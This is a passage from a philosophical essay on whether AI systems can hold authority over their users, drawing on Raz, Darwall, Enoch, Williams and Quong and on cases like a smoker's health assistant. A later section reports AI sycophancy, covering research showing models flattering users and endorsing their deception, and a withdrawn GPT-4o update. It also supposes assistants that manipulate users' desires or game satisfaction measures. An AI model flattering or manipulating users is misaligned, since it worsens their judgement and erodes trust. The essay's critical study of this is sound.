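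Imperative phrasing doesn't show that an instruction is a directive in this sense. According to Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, to command people is to communicate the intention of putting them under an obligation by that very communication. A recipe tells cooks to whisk the eggs, but its author has no such intention. The navigation app's instructions are similar. If the driver ignores one, the app calculates another route. The scheduling agent comes closest to commanding, since its message is supposed to settle what the technician does. But a technician who ignores it will hear from the employer, and the employer, not the agent, intends the technician to have a duty.

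### If the AI is an instrument

Someone might conclude that AI systems are instruments, like thermometers, and that nobody obeys a thermometer. McMyler has a related objection to Raz. Suppose a woman guesses that a room is at 18 degrees and then reads 22 on a good thermometer. She drops her guess rather than averaging the two figures, so the reading replaces her own reasons, as Raz thought a directive should. But she has still made up her own mind about the temperature, using a tool, whereas a soldier who stays at the bridge on an officer's orders has let the officer settle the question. Since pre-emption occurs in both cases, it cannot be what distinguishes depending on another agent from using an instrument.

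McMyler distinguishes relying on a person's authority from relying on an instrument by who is responsible. When people believe or act on another person's authority, they share responsibility with that person, who can be asked to defend what they said or ordered. People who rely on a thermometer do not share responsibility with it.

If AI is an instrument, the case for relying on it is as strong as before, since the dealer's AI still predicts 90% of repairs correctly. Wolff's worry about autonomy is less pressing, because the dealer who follows the AI isn't submitting to anyone's will, except perhaps that of the people who designed it. But the dealer also has no duty to obey the AI and remains responsible for each purchase. The AI's prediction that a car would need no repairs may show that buying it was sensible, but it doesn't make anyone else answerable for the decision, as an order sometimes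 does.

Chatbots are not quite like thermometers, because a user can ask a chatbot to justify its advice, and its argument may show the user that the advice was bad. But giving an argument does not make the chatbot answerable for the result. If a tenant loses a deposit by following a chatbot's advice, it would be pointless to demand an apology or compensation from the chatbot, though it might make sense to demand them from the company that runs it.

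### Darwall on standing

For Darwall, the essence of authority is its connection with responsibility. His standard example is someone standing on your foot. You could tell them it hurts, which would give them a reason to move, or you could demand that they move. The demand presupposes that you have the standing to make it and that they are answerable to you if they ignore it. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas 2011) explains that on this account authority, valid demands, accountability and the reasons that demands create all imply one another, and nothing outside this circle can establish any of them. In *From the Second Person*, an interview with 3:AM Magazine, Darwall applied the idea to the interview itself. By agreeing to take part, he gave the interviewer the standing to expect answers, which is different from merely predicting that he would reply.

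On Darwall's view, Raz's normal justification condition offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. That you would do better by following someone's orders may be a good reason to follow them, but it doesn't give that person the standing to issue them. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall agreed with Raz that authoritative directives pre-empt other reasons, but argued that they do so because the people subject to them are accountable for complying.

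One of Darwall's counterexamples applies readily to AI. An alarm clock plays a recording: "You must get out of bed now!" The sleeper might do better by treating this as a binding order, but Darwall thought it would not be one, and that nobody could blame the sleeper for disobeying. He thought the same would be true if the sleeper hired a person to stand by the bed and give the orders.

Star and Delmas side with Raz. They imagine a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline, and see nothing odd in saying that the coach's order to get up at seven has authority over him. If he stays in bed, people can criticise him as imprudent even if they wouldn't call him immoral. Star and Delmas suspect that examples like Darwall's seem persuasive because people rarely know what is best for another adult. When someone does know, as when a stranger shouts that the ice is giving way, the instruction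 seems authoritative. They conclude that even an alarm clock might have practical authority if it reliably gets people to do what they have reason to do.

Star and Delmas can reach this conclusion because they define practical authority more broadly, as any normative authority over action rather than belief. If practical authority has to bring a duty to obey, their examples show less. A man who ignores his coach lets himself down. He might also wrong the coach if he had promised to cooperate, but then the promise would explain his duty. Star and Delmas anticipate this reply. They compare the coach with a stranger who has secretly gathered equally accurate information about someone and turns up with a life-changing instruction. Many people would say that only the coach has authority. Darwall's supporters could explain this by the agreement with the coach, but Raz could say that the person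 has good grounds for trusting the coach and none for trusting the stranger.

The two explanations give different answers for AI systems. Suppose a person subscribes to a coaching app with an excellent published record. The record gives them good grounds to trust the app, so on the explanation available to Raz it could have authority. Their contract, however, is with the company, and it typically obliges them to pay the fee, not to get up at seven because the app tells them to.

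### The financial expert and Raz's concession

Darwall's other counterexample, which McBride quotes, concerns expertise. Darwall supposes that he has reasons of self-interest to save for retirement, that he would act on them best by following a financial expert's directives, and that nothing else counts against doing so. He thinks it clear that the expert still wouldn't have the standing to order him to invest.

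Raz replied in 2010, agreeing that the expert has epistemic but not practical authority, but he argued that she doesn't meet the normal justification condition either. Once she has told Darwall which fund to choose, her expertise leads him to believe that it is the right one, and from then on she doesn't know better than he does what he should do. McBride reconstructs the reply as combining the knowability condition with a new principle, that the normal justification condition is not met in a matter where the instruction itself leaves the subject knowing as much as the instructor about what to do.

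Because Darwall can know that the expert is reliable, he can learn the answer from her instruction, and she then loses the advantage that seemed to give her authority. This happens with each new instruction, so she never acquires authority over his investments in general.

This is a large concession when applied to AI. Raz's most obvious way for an authority to pass his test was to know more than its subjects, and the dealer's AI passes in that way. But when it predicts that a car will need a new gearbox, a dealer who knows the AI's record will believe the prediction and doesn't need an order. So on Raz's own account, an AI whose only advantage is knowing the answer is an adviser.

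The concession may be too large. Raz's best example in 2006 was the law on drug safety, and a patient who learns that the regulator has banned a drug can also conclude that it is probably dangerous. If the ban were only evidence of danger, the regulator would have no more authority than the financial expert. Star and Delmas raise this difficulty in a footnote, saying that if Raz makes the conditions on what subjects can know too weak, it becomes implausible that there is any practical authority, and if he makes them too strong, only epistemic authority remains. Raz has an answer for part of the regulator's work. Somebody has to decide how safe a drug must be, and until they do, there is no exact threshold for patients to learn. He said that his reply to Darwall doesn't extend to directives that fix vague boundaries like this one or that coordinate people.

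The reply doesn't cover the alarm clock either. The sleeper already knows they should get up but lacks the will. Raz had listed a steadier will among the ways of meeting his condition, so he cannot dismiss the clock as a mere source of information. He could dismiss it on the grounds that it isn't an agent and has no view about what the sleeper ought to do. If the recording expresses anyone's view, it is the sleeper's own from the night before. An AI that a gambler has set up to block betting sites and tell the gambler to stop is in much the same position. Its instructions may be worth treating as final, but they are the gambler's instructions to themselves.

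### Being smarter, and having a right

Himma also argues from self-interest for weighing reasons rather than excluding them. If a patient can get the benefit of a doctor's knowledge by giving the advice great weight, it is in the patient's interest to do that and keep acting on their own judgement.

Himma allows that it might be rational to let an adviser's view replace one's own if the adviser is infallible and sincere, or if one knows oneself to be a hopeless judge of one's own interests. More realistically, an ordinary patient may know so little that second-guessing a competent doctor risks a disastrous mistake. Himma admits that how often this happens is an empirical question, but he thinks it is at least not unusual for people to be able to second-guess an authority competently. His example is cancer patients who check their doctors' advice against recent research.

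Better AI would presumably put more people in the exceptional position, at least in the fields where it is far ahead of them. But the exceptions concern only what it is prudent for the patient to do. They don't give the doctor a right to the patient's obedience, so a patient who refuses good advice may suffer for it but hasn't disobeyed anyone. As the title of Himma's article has it, being smarter than someone doesn't give you a right to tell them what to do. Himma also rejects the normal justification condition as an account of when a state is morally legitimate.

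In *Challenging Authority* (1991), Hurd argued that laws cannot create duties by themselves either. She distinguished advice, requests and commands much as Raz did, but thought the idea of a binding command incoherent, because rational people act on the balance of reasons as they see it, and a command is meant to stop them from doing so. She concluded that if laws have any authority, it is theoretical, meaning that they can be good evidence of what people ought to do anyway.

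If Hurd is right, all authority is advisory, so an AI that can only advise people lacks no kind of authority that a legislature has. The law and the AI would both be sources of evidence about what people ought to do, and people should give more credence to whichever is more reliable on the question. She held that such authority can extend even to a person's own feelings, since a therapist may know better than a patient that the patient is angry with their parents. So on her view, an AI could in principle be an authority for its users on most subjects.

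Hurd's view works better for drug safety than for traffic. Before a country chooses a side of the road, there is no fact about which side drivers ought to use, so a law requiring them to keep left cannot be evidence of one. A supporter of Hurd could say the law is evidence of what other drivers will do. That would explain why keeping left is sensible, but not why most people think drivers have a duty to obey a police officer who waves them to the right.

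### The strongest case for advice only

Someone who rejects Hurd's view about law can still hold that AI systems only advise. The best argument for this uses a distinction from David Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011). Enoch asks the reader to imagine that he has written a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest them. They have no reason to read it until he asks them to look at the draft and tell him what they think, and his request gives them one. He calls this robust reason-giving.

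People can also affect each other's reasons in more modest ways. They can point out a reason someone already has, which Enoch calls epistemic reason-giving, or change the facts so that an existing reason applies, which he calls triggering. A review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates triggering with a price increase. The increase may give a shopper a reason to buy less, but only because the shopper already had a reason not to spend the rent money.

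AI systems seem to affect their users' reasons only by revealing reasons that already exist or by changing the facts. A navigation app that warns of an accident ahead reveals a reason to take another road. An agent that reserves a table for eight o'clock changes a fact, which gives its user a reason to be at the restaurant by eight. Changing someone's reasons in this way doesn't require authority, since a burst pipe at the restaurant could take the same reason away.

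Enoch explains robust reason-giving partly by the speaker's intentions. The person making a request intends to give the hearer a reason, lets the hearer know this, and intends the reason to depend on the hearer's recognising the intention. It is disputed whether any AI system has such intentions, but they wouldn't be enough anyway. A passer-by who asks you for £500 may have all of them and still not give you a reason to pay. Enoch says that robust reason-giving also depends on the normative background, such as a friendship or an office that makes the speaker's wishes count. Even a future AI with real intentions would need something in the background that makes its say-so count before it could create a duty for its user. Its accuracy can't supply this, because accuracy is a reason to believe what it tells people. Making the AI more accurate would therefore make it a better adviser but wouldn't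 help it gain the power to command.

Raz could object that the normal justification condition is itself the background, since everyone has reason to follow whoever would guide them better. But after his concession about the financial expert, he can't say this when the guide's only advantage is knowledge. The argument therefore seems sound for most of what people now ask chatbots, such as which fund to choose or what a pain in the chest might be.

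This argument's weak point is that the hearer's background reason can come from someone other than the speaker. Enoch argued that even robust reason-giving is a special form of triggering. The hearer already has a conditional reason, such as a reason to do what a friend asks, and the request triggers it. The heating company can create the same kind of reason by telling its technicians to repair whichever boiler the scheduling agent assigns. Each message then triggers a duty that the technicians owe to the company, and the agent needs neither intentions nor standing.

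### Authority borrowed from an institution

Machines already pass on orders in this way. Hurd begins her discussion of commands with a driver who stops at a red light at two in the morning, on an empty road with perfect visibility, and feels unable to drive on. She calls the light a mechanical device that seems to function as a command. The driver owes nothing to the light itself. If the driver has a duty to wait, it is because the law requires people to stop at red lights, and the highway authority uses the device to show when. McMyler likewise allows that some instruments, such as road signs, have an authority derived from their makers.

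An institution can lend an AI only the authority the institution itself has. A software company has no authority over its customers' diets, so its chatbot can't order them to eat less salt. If a hospital recommends the chatbot to its patients, the advice becomes more credible but not binding, since competent adults may refuse their doctors' advice too. The heating company has some authority over its technicians during working hours, so it can lend the scheduling agent the power to choose which boiler they work on next, but not power over their private lives.

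People can also create the background themselves. The neighbours with the damaged wall could agree to let an AI system decide who pays. If the system assigns the cost to one of them, that neighbour has a duty to pay, for the same reason as when they agreed to a human arbitrator. But the duty is to the other neighbour, who kept their side of the agreement and can complain if the first doesn't pay.

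On Raz's account, the quality of an AI still matters after an institution has adopted it. If a company's scheduling agent regularly sends technicians to the wrong addresses, the technicians may serve customers better by arranging the visits among themselves. The company's instruction to follow the agent would then lose its legitimate authority over scheduling. The company might still be able to dismiss technicians for ignoring it, just as a corrupt drug law can still carry penalties.

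It must also be possible to see the output as the institution's view of what people should do. This is easy when an official reads an AI's draft decision, agrees with it and signs it, but it is still possible when nobody reads the individual decisions. A legislature that ties tax thresholds to inflation doesn't know next year's threshold, but it does hold the view that the threshold should be whatever the index gives. An institution that adopts an AI's outputs in advance holds the same kind of view. That view has less content, though, as the outputs become harder to foresee. The legislature knows roughly how much the index can change the threshold, whereas officials who adopt the judgements of a system they don't understand may be committing themselves to instructions that none of them would have endorsed.

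An institution that lends its authority to an AI must answer for the result. A technician who ignores the company's scheduling agent is accountable to the company, and the company is accountable to the technician if the agent sends them to a house with a known gas leak. The company may have a claim against the developer that sold it the system, but it remains responsible to the technician because the technician's duty to follow the agent came from the company.

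An institution that issues an AI's instructions under its own authority must answer for them, which includes being able to explain them. Its authority is most open to challenge when it can't. Suppose a tax office uses an AI to assess what people owe, and a shopkeeper receives a demand for an extra £2,400. If she asks why, and the official can reply only that the system's assessments are correct 97% of the time, the official has defended the office's decision to use the system but hasn't told her what in her accounts led to the demand. She can't tell whether her assessment is among the 3% that are wrong. The office can still correct a mistake and refund the money, but only if somebody there can find the mistake.

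## Must the AI serve what a person has reason to do, or what the person wants?

Dana smokes twenty cigarettes a day. She uses an AI health assistant with access to her medical records to plan her meals and track her blood pressure tablets. Her latest scan shows early signs of lung disease, so she has strong reason to stop smoking. She knows the risks, but says she enjoys smoking, doesn't want to stop, and would like the assistant to stick to meals and tablets.

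Raz's normal justification condition refers to the reasons that apply to people, which he thought don't generally depend on what they believe or want. Dana's lungs give her a reason to stop smoking even if she doesn't care about them, just as ice on a bridge gives a driver a reason to slow down even before the driver notices it. If the assistant drew up a plan for cutting down, Dana would act on her reasons better by following it than by deciding for herself, since she would decide to carry on. On this objective reading, the assistant could have authority over Dana in pursuit of a goal she has rejected, unless the independence condition exempts the matter.

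An AI may be unable to bind anyone unless an institution gives it authority. But even if an assistant only gives advice, its designers must choose whether that advice should serve Dana's health or what Dana wants.

Raz took people's wants into account. He argued in *The Morality of Freedom* that people's well-being depends largely on their success in worthwhile goals they have adopted, so a person who has taken up the cello has reasons to practise that other people lack. But a person who gives up on their health still has reasons to protect it.

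### Williams on reasons and motivation

The philosopher Bernard Williams denied that people have reasons unconnected with anything they care about. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) he argued that a person's reasons depend on what he called their subjective motivational set, which includes loyalties, projects, and habits of evaluation and feeling as well as desires. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from the motivations they already have.

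Williams's main argument was that reasons must be able to explain what people do. Dana could stop smoking because of the scan only if it connected with something that moves her, such as a wish to live to see her daughter's children. If it didn't, Williams thought, anyone who still insisted that she had a reason to stop would be saying something false or incoherent, or saying something else in a misleading way.

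On Williams's view, a person can want to do something without having a reason to do it. In his best-known example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is holding a glass of petrol that he believes is gin. Williams denied that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because his wish to drink it rests on a false belief. He also discussed someone who needs medicine but denies any interest in being well. If the denial is sincere, rests on no mistake and would survive deliberation, the person has no reason in Williams's sense to take the medicine. But Williams added that we seldom know all this to be true and often suspect that the person really wants to be well.

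So Raz and Williams would agree about most smokers, because most care about something that smoking threatens. They would disagree about Dana only if she had the facts, had thought them through, and still found no motive to stop. If sound deliberation included concern for one's own future, every smoker who deliberated soundly would have a reason to stop, and Williams's view would come close to Raz's. But Williams refused to include this concern, because some people don't care about their futures.

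### A test that uses the person's own aims

Raz's condition can be rewritten to fit Williams's view, so that a party has authority over a person on some matter only if the person would achieve their own aims better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves.

Dana's brother Sam also smokes, but he has tried to quit three times and wants to try again. An assistant that gets him through the bad evenings passes the aims-based test because it helps him do what he has set out to do. The same assistant fails the test for Dana, at least if her stated aim is her real one. The main attraction of this version is that nobody gets authority over her merely by having a better theory of how she should live.

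The test does less well when aims rest on mistakes. Suppose Dana doesn't want to stop smoking because she falsely believes that, after thirty years, stopping would make no difference to her lungs. If the test takes her aims as they stand, an assistant could pass it by helping her smoke in comfort and never mentioning the error. The test could instead use the aims she would have without her false beliefs, as Williams did with the petrol, but then somebody must decide which beliefs are false and what she would want without them. That is easy for a belief about lungs, but much harder for a belief such as "smoking is what makes my job bearable", which is partly a judgement about what makes a life go well. The more of these beliefs the assistant corrects, the closer the test comes to the objective one.

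Correcting beliefs also doesn't help people who want little because they have learned to expect little, since they may already have all their facts right. Raz's test, unlike the aims-based version, lets us say that they have reason to want more.

The problem is worse when the AI changes what people want. Suppose two assistants each have 100 users who want to stop smoking. The first helps 30 of them stop, and the other 70 keep smoking but still want to stop. The second helps only 10 stop but persuades 80 others that smoking suits them, so that they no longer want to stop. The first assistant succeeds with 30 people whether we judge by the aims they started with or the aims they have at the end, but the second succeeds with 10 by their starting aims and 90 by their final ones.

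Judging an assistant by the aims people had at the start would prevent this trick, but it would also count legitimate changes of mind as failures. If a user learned from an assistant that running a marathon would ruin her knees and decided to swim instead, the assistant would fail the test. The test therefore needs to specify which changes in aims are acceptable. Requiring that changes come from true information and good argument, not flattery or repetition, would be a start. But someone who knows only what people wanted before and after can't apply that rule.

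### The charge of paternalism

Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, thinks Raz's test gives other people too much authority because it covers every kind of reason. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Marshall, he accepts the test in cases like a serious accident where a bystander who is a doctor tells the other bystanders what to do. He thinks they have a duty, within limits, to obey her, because that is how each can best help the victims. But he also imagines someone who has most reason to stop watching repeats of a favourite sitcom and learn chess, and who would be more likely to do so by treating an aunt's directives as binding. He says the aunt doesn't gain authority over how this person spends their evenings, because the person's reasons have nothing to do with her or anyone else.

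Quong would limit the test to duties of justice, so a party could gain authority only by helping people fulfil what they owe to others. On his version, the health assistant might have authority over whether Dana smokes in a car with her young nephew, if its directives led her to treat him better, but it couldn't have authority over whether she smokes on her own balcony.

Quong defines paternalism as trying to benefit someone partly because one judges that they can't be relied on to choose well. It needn't involve force. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, discusses Quong's example of a woman who expects her boyfriend to watch football instead of finishing a conference paper, so she offers him dinner at his favourite restaurant if he finishes it. A health service would be acting paternalistically in the same way if it had its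 assistant offer Dana a voucher for each week without cigarettes because it assumed she would choose badly without one. Quong thinks such treatment of competent adults is presumptively wrong, although strong enough reasons can justify it.

Quong isn't persuaded by the reply that the independence condition already protects personal decisions. He says that in many cases getting a decision right matters more than making it autonomously, but that even then nobody else gains authority over a choice that concerns only the person making it.

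The smoking case seems to me to favour Quong. The more harm a choice does, the more important it is to choose correctly, so the independence condition may protect Dana least on the decision that matters most to her health. A defender of Raz could answer that deciding for oneself what risks to take with one's own body is also very important. That might exempt Dana's smoking, but two people could apply Raz's condition carefully and still disagree about her case.

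Another reply is that authority over people doesn't include a right to coerce them. The legal philosopher Ripstein describes a dominant tradition in political philosophy that treats the state's authority as the primary question and coercion as a secondary one that raises further considerations. If that tradition is right, the assistant could have authority over Dana's smoking without anyone being entitled to hide her cigarettes or raise her insurance premium. Raz himself thought that, because autonomy is important, states may use coercion only to prevent harm.

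According to Billingham, Quong denies that states can separate duties from enforcement so easily. Legitimate state action both creates duties to comply and may be enforced, and Quong thinks neither follows from the fact that people would do better by obeying. The reply about force also leaves the duty in place. If the assistant has practical authority over Dana, she fails in a duty every time she lights a cigarette. Even if nobody may stop her, that would be surprising, because she is harming only herself.

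AI systems make another of Quong's objections more pressing. Raz opposed coercing people out of bad choices partly because prison takes away their good options too. Quong asks what Raz could say against a technology, such as a kind of hypnosis, that stopped people from considering bad options without affecting the good ones. An assistant that learned when Dana was most open to persuasion, and brought up smoking only then, would be a mild version of this. Raz counted manipulation as a violation of autonomy, but he also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue the good. On that view, it's hard to see what Dana loses if she can no longer bring herself to smoke but can still choose everything else.

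Billingham points out that Quong's account of why paternalism is wrong depends on a particular liberal view of respect for people. On a rival view, which puts people's capacity for autonomy first, interventions that protect this capacity needn't be objectionable. That view might justify some pressure on smokers whose addiction leaves them little control. It gives a weaker argument for overruling someone like Dana, who says she likes smoking, unless there is evidence that she would say otherwise without the addiction.

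### Having the final say and living by one's commitments

Much of the dispute depends on what autonomy is. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch 2023) distinguishes two values called autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over what happens in one's life, and non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. Enoch describes himself as committed to a diet but giving in to a fancy dessert. The choice is his, so he has sovereignty, but it conflicts with what he cares about most. If his son takes the dessert away, his life goes more as he wants, but he has lost the final say.

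Sam is in Enoch's position. An assistant that refused to add cigarettes to his shopping order would keep him closer to his commitments but would override him if he insisted. The same refusal would override Dana without bringing her closer to her commitments, because she has no commitment to stopping. The aims-based test protects non-alienation but not sovereignty, so it would let the assistant overrule Sam for the sake of a goal that he really has. Raz's normal justification condition protects neither value directly and leaves that to the independence condition.

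Enoch argues that full autonomy requires both values, connected in the right way. He imagines that he keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by bacon, and that the owner of his cafeteria puts the bacon below eye level, so he doesn't take any. He could still have taken it, and he has kept to his commitments. But he kept to them largely because of where the owner put the bacon, not because he decided to. Enoch thinks something of value is missing, though he doesn't conclude that such nudges are always wrong.

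This helps explain why an assistant could leave Sam less than fully autonomous even if he stops smoking and keeps the final say. If it quietly moves cigarettes to the bottom of his shopping suggestions, its design is part of why he stopped, whereas if he tells it to do this, his own decision is part of why. Asking users first therefore seems better than steering them silently, even towards what they already want. Dana will say no when asked, so the assistant should not steer her.

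Enoch's distinction also gives a reason, independent of anyone's opinion of Dana's competence, to object to an assistant that overrules her. He rejects accounts such as Quong's, on which the wrong of paternalism depends on a negative judgement about the other person's abilities. Dana would lose the final say even if the assistant were right that she chooses badly and its builders thought highly of her.

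### When reasons do not rank the options

So far the assistant has had a better answer than the user, but for some choices there may be no better answer. *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot, 2008) discusses a choice between two careers. Career A has a very good salary and an average working environment, and B has an average salary and a very pleasant working environment. Boot scores A at 10 for salary and 5 for environment, and B at 5 and 10.

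Suppose Amir has to choose between careers A and B, and neither seems better to him. That doesn't show that they are equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary in A would make it the better career, but a small raise often doesn't settle such a choice. Raz concluded that the options are incomparable, because no common measure relates salary to pleasant surroundings. He thought Amir can use reason to see that both careers are sensible, but not to decide between them, so he chooses by will.

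The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options are comparable after all. A career C, with a terrible salary of 1 and the same average environment as A, is clearly worse than B. Suppose its salary rises a little at a time until it matches A's. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make comparable careers incomparable, so each improved version, including A itself, is comparable with B. Since A is neither better nor worse than B, nor equal to it, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

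Boot objects that the comparison changes once the salary passes 5. Below that, the career is worse than B in both pay and pleasantness, so comparing them requires no trade-off. Above it, the career pays better than B but is less pleasant, so comparing them requires the kind of trade-off whose possibility was in dispute. He adds that parity would make no practical difference, because Amir's reasons for taking either A or B don't outweigh his reasons for taking the other, whether the two are incomparable or on a par.

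A judge needs a rate of exchange between salary and environment to weigh A against B precisely. If one point of salary is worth 1.1 points of environment, A scores 16 and B 15.5, so A wins. If it is worth 0.9, A scores 14 and B 14.5, so B wins. If nothing in Amir's situation fixes the rate, then an AI that recommends A has chosen a rate itself and presented it as a fact about his situation. A more accurate AI wouldn't do any better, because in that case there is no right answer to find. Amir can't conform better to his reasons by following the AI's choice than by making his own, so the AI can't meet the normal justification condition by judging better.

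The AI might still meet the condition by sparing Amir a month of worry, though tossing a coin would do that too. Chang's later work suggests that by letting either one decide, he could lose the chance to settle the choice through his own commitment. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she argued that when people's given reasons run out, they can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it. Amir could make himself someone for whom the pleasant office counts for more. An AI could tell him that it counts for more, but it couldn't commit him to that. If he accepts what the AI tells him and throws himself into the job, the commitment is still his, and the AI has contributed no more than a coin toss would have.

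A better judge could still help Amir by ruling out career C or pointing out that the firm offering A is close to bankruptcy. When a choice feels impossible, Amir may not be able to tell whether it has a hidden answer or none, and the judge might be able to tell him when an answer exists. If there is none, the most useful thing it could tell him is that neither career is better.

### What developers tell AI systems to serve

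AI companies have had to decide which of these their products should serve. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI ranked instructions by their source. Its own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Within those limits, the model is supposed to do what the user asks. OpenAI also told its models to push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests, but it tied those interests to the user's own long-term goals and left the final decision to the user. This is close to the aims-based test, with added protection for sovereignty.

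Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to including a conception of the user's good. Anthropic wants Claude to attend to what people ask for, the goals behind the request, their long-term well-being, and their right to make decisions about their own lives. It warns against paternalism and accepts that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. This appeal to reflection resembles Williams's appeal to deliberation and has the same weakness, since somebody has to judge what a user would endorse.

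On the objective reading, the models might have authority over Dana, but neither company asks its models to claim it. Both companies allow a model to tell her about the risks of smoking and would leave the decision to her.

Training can reward chatbots for behavior that differs from their developers' written guidelines. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, so the answers people like become more frequent. Ratings measure whether people are pleased at the time, which differs from what they have reason to do and often from what they are trying to achieve. One result is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it because it was too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up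 and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this had helped weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human respondents in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating others. The researchers then ran two experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom talked to an AI about a real conflict of their own. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

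These experiments show that user satisfaction can rise as users' judgement gets worse, much as in the example of the assistant that talked smokers out of wanting to stop. A developer who measured success by Dana's ratings would probably end up with an assistant that tells her a cigarette after a hard day is perfectly understandable. She might trust it more than one that told her, once and accurately, that stopping now would still help her lungs. The experiments measured people's attitudes and intentions after short exchanges, so they don't show how much damage sycophancy does over months.

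## Which decisions should people make themselves, even if they decide worse?

People shouldn't defer to chatbots that flatter their users, because those chatbots judge badly. Under Raz's independence condition, people should decide some matters themselves even when a system would choose better, because deciding them for oneself is worth more than deciding them well. Raz gave no list of these matters, but in 2006 he illustrated the condition with two cases that work in different ways.

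Parents let children make choices that the parents could make better, because making choices teaches them to choose better. A ten-year-old who spends her birthday money on a toy that breaks within a week has chosen worse than her father would have, but she may choose better next time. Choosing can also be part of what makes the result good. In some cultures, a marriage is good partly because the partners chose each other. A matchmaker with perfect judgement might pick the same man a woman would have picked for herself, but the marriage would still lack something that people in those cultures value.

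The child's independence is a means of learning, so the case for it weakens as she learns. It also gives way when a mistake would do too much harm, so the father who lets her choose the toy doesn't let her choose whether to take her antibiotics. If a board game taught her just as much about money, she wouldn't need to learn by wasting her own. The couple's choice can't be replaced in this way, because the choosing is part of the good. Only a person's own act can satisfy a reason of this kind. For example, a man who has promised to visit his mother in hospital doesn't keep the promise by sending someone else, even if that person is better company.

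Raz limits his claim to some cultures, and this limit matters. Where families arrange marriages, a husband and wife may think a good marriage depends on how they treat each other after the wedding. If so, they lose much less when a better matchmaker chooses for them.

### Does the condition answer the question or repeat it?

Someone could object that Raz's independence condition only restates the moral problem of authority. People want to know when they may give up their own judgement, and they learn only that they may do so when keeping it isn't too important.

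Raz's reply relies on his view that people value their own judgement chiefly because it helps them conform to reason. If he is right, the importance of deciding for oneself can vary from one matter to another, and the general problem becomes many smaller ones. Some of these are easy, since few people want to test their own medicines. But the reply doesn't settle the difficult ones, such as whether Dana should decide for herself about smoking.

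It is also doubtful that the independence condition adds anything to the normal justification condition. If a woman has a reason to choose her own husband, and only her own choice can satisfy it, she conforms less well to her reasons by obeying the matchmaker, so the normal justification condition already fails. The same is true of the child who has a reason to learn. On this reading, the independence condition is a warning to count reasons that a comparison of results leaves out, and that warning is useful for AI. Suppose a developer showed that couples its system matched were more likely to be together after five years than couples who met by themselves. The figures would not show whether the couples had lost anything by being matched.

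Raz conceded that the value of deciding well and the value of deciding for oneself may be incommensurable, which would leave it undetermined whether a person is subject to authority. Suppose a school has an AI system that predicts exam results much better than its pupils can. Priya, who is sixteen, would raise her chance of a place on the university course she wants from 50% to 70% by taking the subjects the system picks. But choosing for herself what to study also has value. If there is no fact about how many percentage points that value is worth, it is neither true nor false that the system's choice has authority over her.

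This may not matter much to Priya, since she can reasonably follow the system or ignore it. It matters more to a school that wants to make the system's choices compulsory, because the school would be claiming that Priya has a duty to take certain subjects. It can't justify that claim if there is no answer to whether she has the duty.

### Choosing a partner or a vocation

AI systems can take part in a personal decision by giving advice, drafting something for the person to use, or making the decision. Whether any of these defeats the purpose of deciding for oneself depends on which part of the matter has to be the person's own.

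A person who asks an AI for advice about a partner still makes the choice, as people do when they consult friends. If a chatbot points out that a woman's boyfriend has lied about money three times, she has better grounds for her decision. Having a chatbot draft messages does more harm than it seems to, because the other person is choosing too. If a man courts a woman for two months with messages that a chatbot wrote, she chooses him partly on evidence that isn't about him, so the drafting damages her choice more than his. Letting an AI choose a spouse defeats the point wherever people value a marriage because they chose it themselves. A dating app that narrows thousands of people down to ten is an intermediate case, since the couple still choose each other, but from a set that neither of them chose.

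A vocation depends less on who picked it. A man who trained as a nurse because no other course had places left may find that nursing is what he wants to do with his life. He has to make the commitment himself, for reasons Chang's account of commitment explains, but he need not have chosen the course. An AI system could have placed him on it without spoiling the vocation. Raz's point about children still applies, however. Young people find out what they care about partly by trying things that don't suit them, and a system that sent everyone straight to their best match would spare them that trouble but also deprive them of what they learn from it.

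Having an AI draft a job application usually does little harm, as long as the application is true. But in an example from Anthropic, a person considering a new job sends a cover letter written by Claude that stresses qualifications they aren't confident in and leaves out what draws them to the work. The employer gets a misleading picture of the applicant, who may get a job they wouldn't have sought if they had written the letter themselves.

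### Writing an apology or a eulogy

An apology is supposed to show that the person who did wrong understands it and accepts responsibility. Advice can help someone who doesn't see why a friend is hurt, since they may find out by describing the quarrel to a chatbot and so apologise more sincerely. Asking the chatbot for a draft is riskier, because if the wrongdoer sends it without thinking about it, the friend will credit them with an understanding they may not have. The friend isn't misled if the wrongdoer rewrites the draft until it says what they have come to believe. An AI agent that noticed a missed birthday and sent an apology by itself would not have apologised on anyone's behalf, because nobody would yet have regretted anything.

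A rough test for an apology to a friend is whether it would still mean something if the friend knew how it was written. Admitting "I asked for help because I kept making excuses" might make the apology better, but "I pasted in what the AI wrote" would usually make it worthless.

People can reasonably accept more help with a eulogy. A eulogy is partly for the mourners, who want to hear the dead person described truthfully and well. Clergy often speak at the funerals of people they never met, using what the family tells them, and an AI system could arrange the family's memories in the same way. But a daughter who speaks at her father's funeral is also doing something for him, and she can do that only with her own memories and feelings. If the system made up anecdotes, the eulogy would fail even by the mourners' standards.

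### Forming a religious conviction

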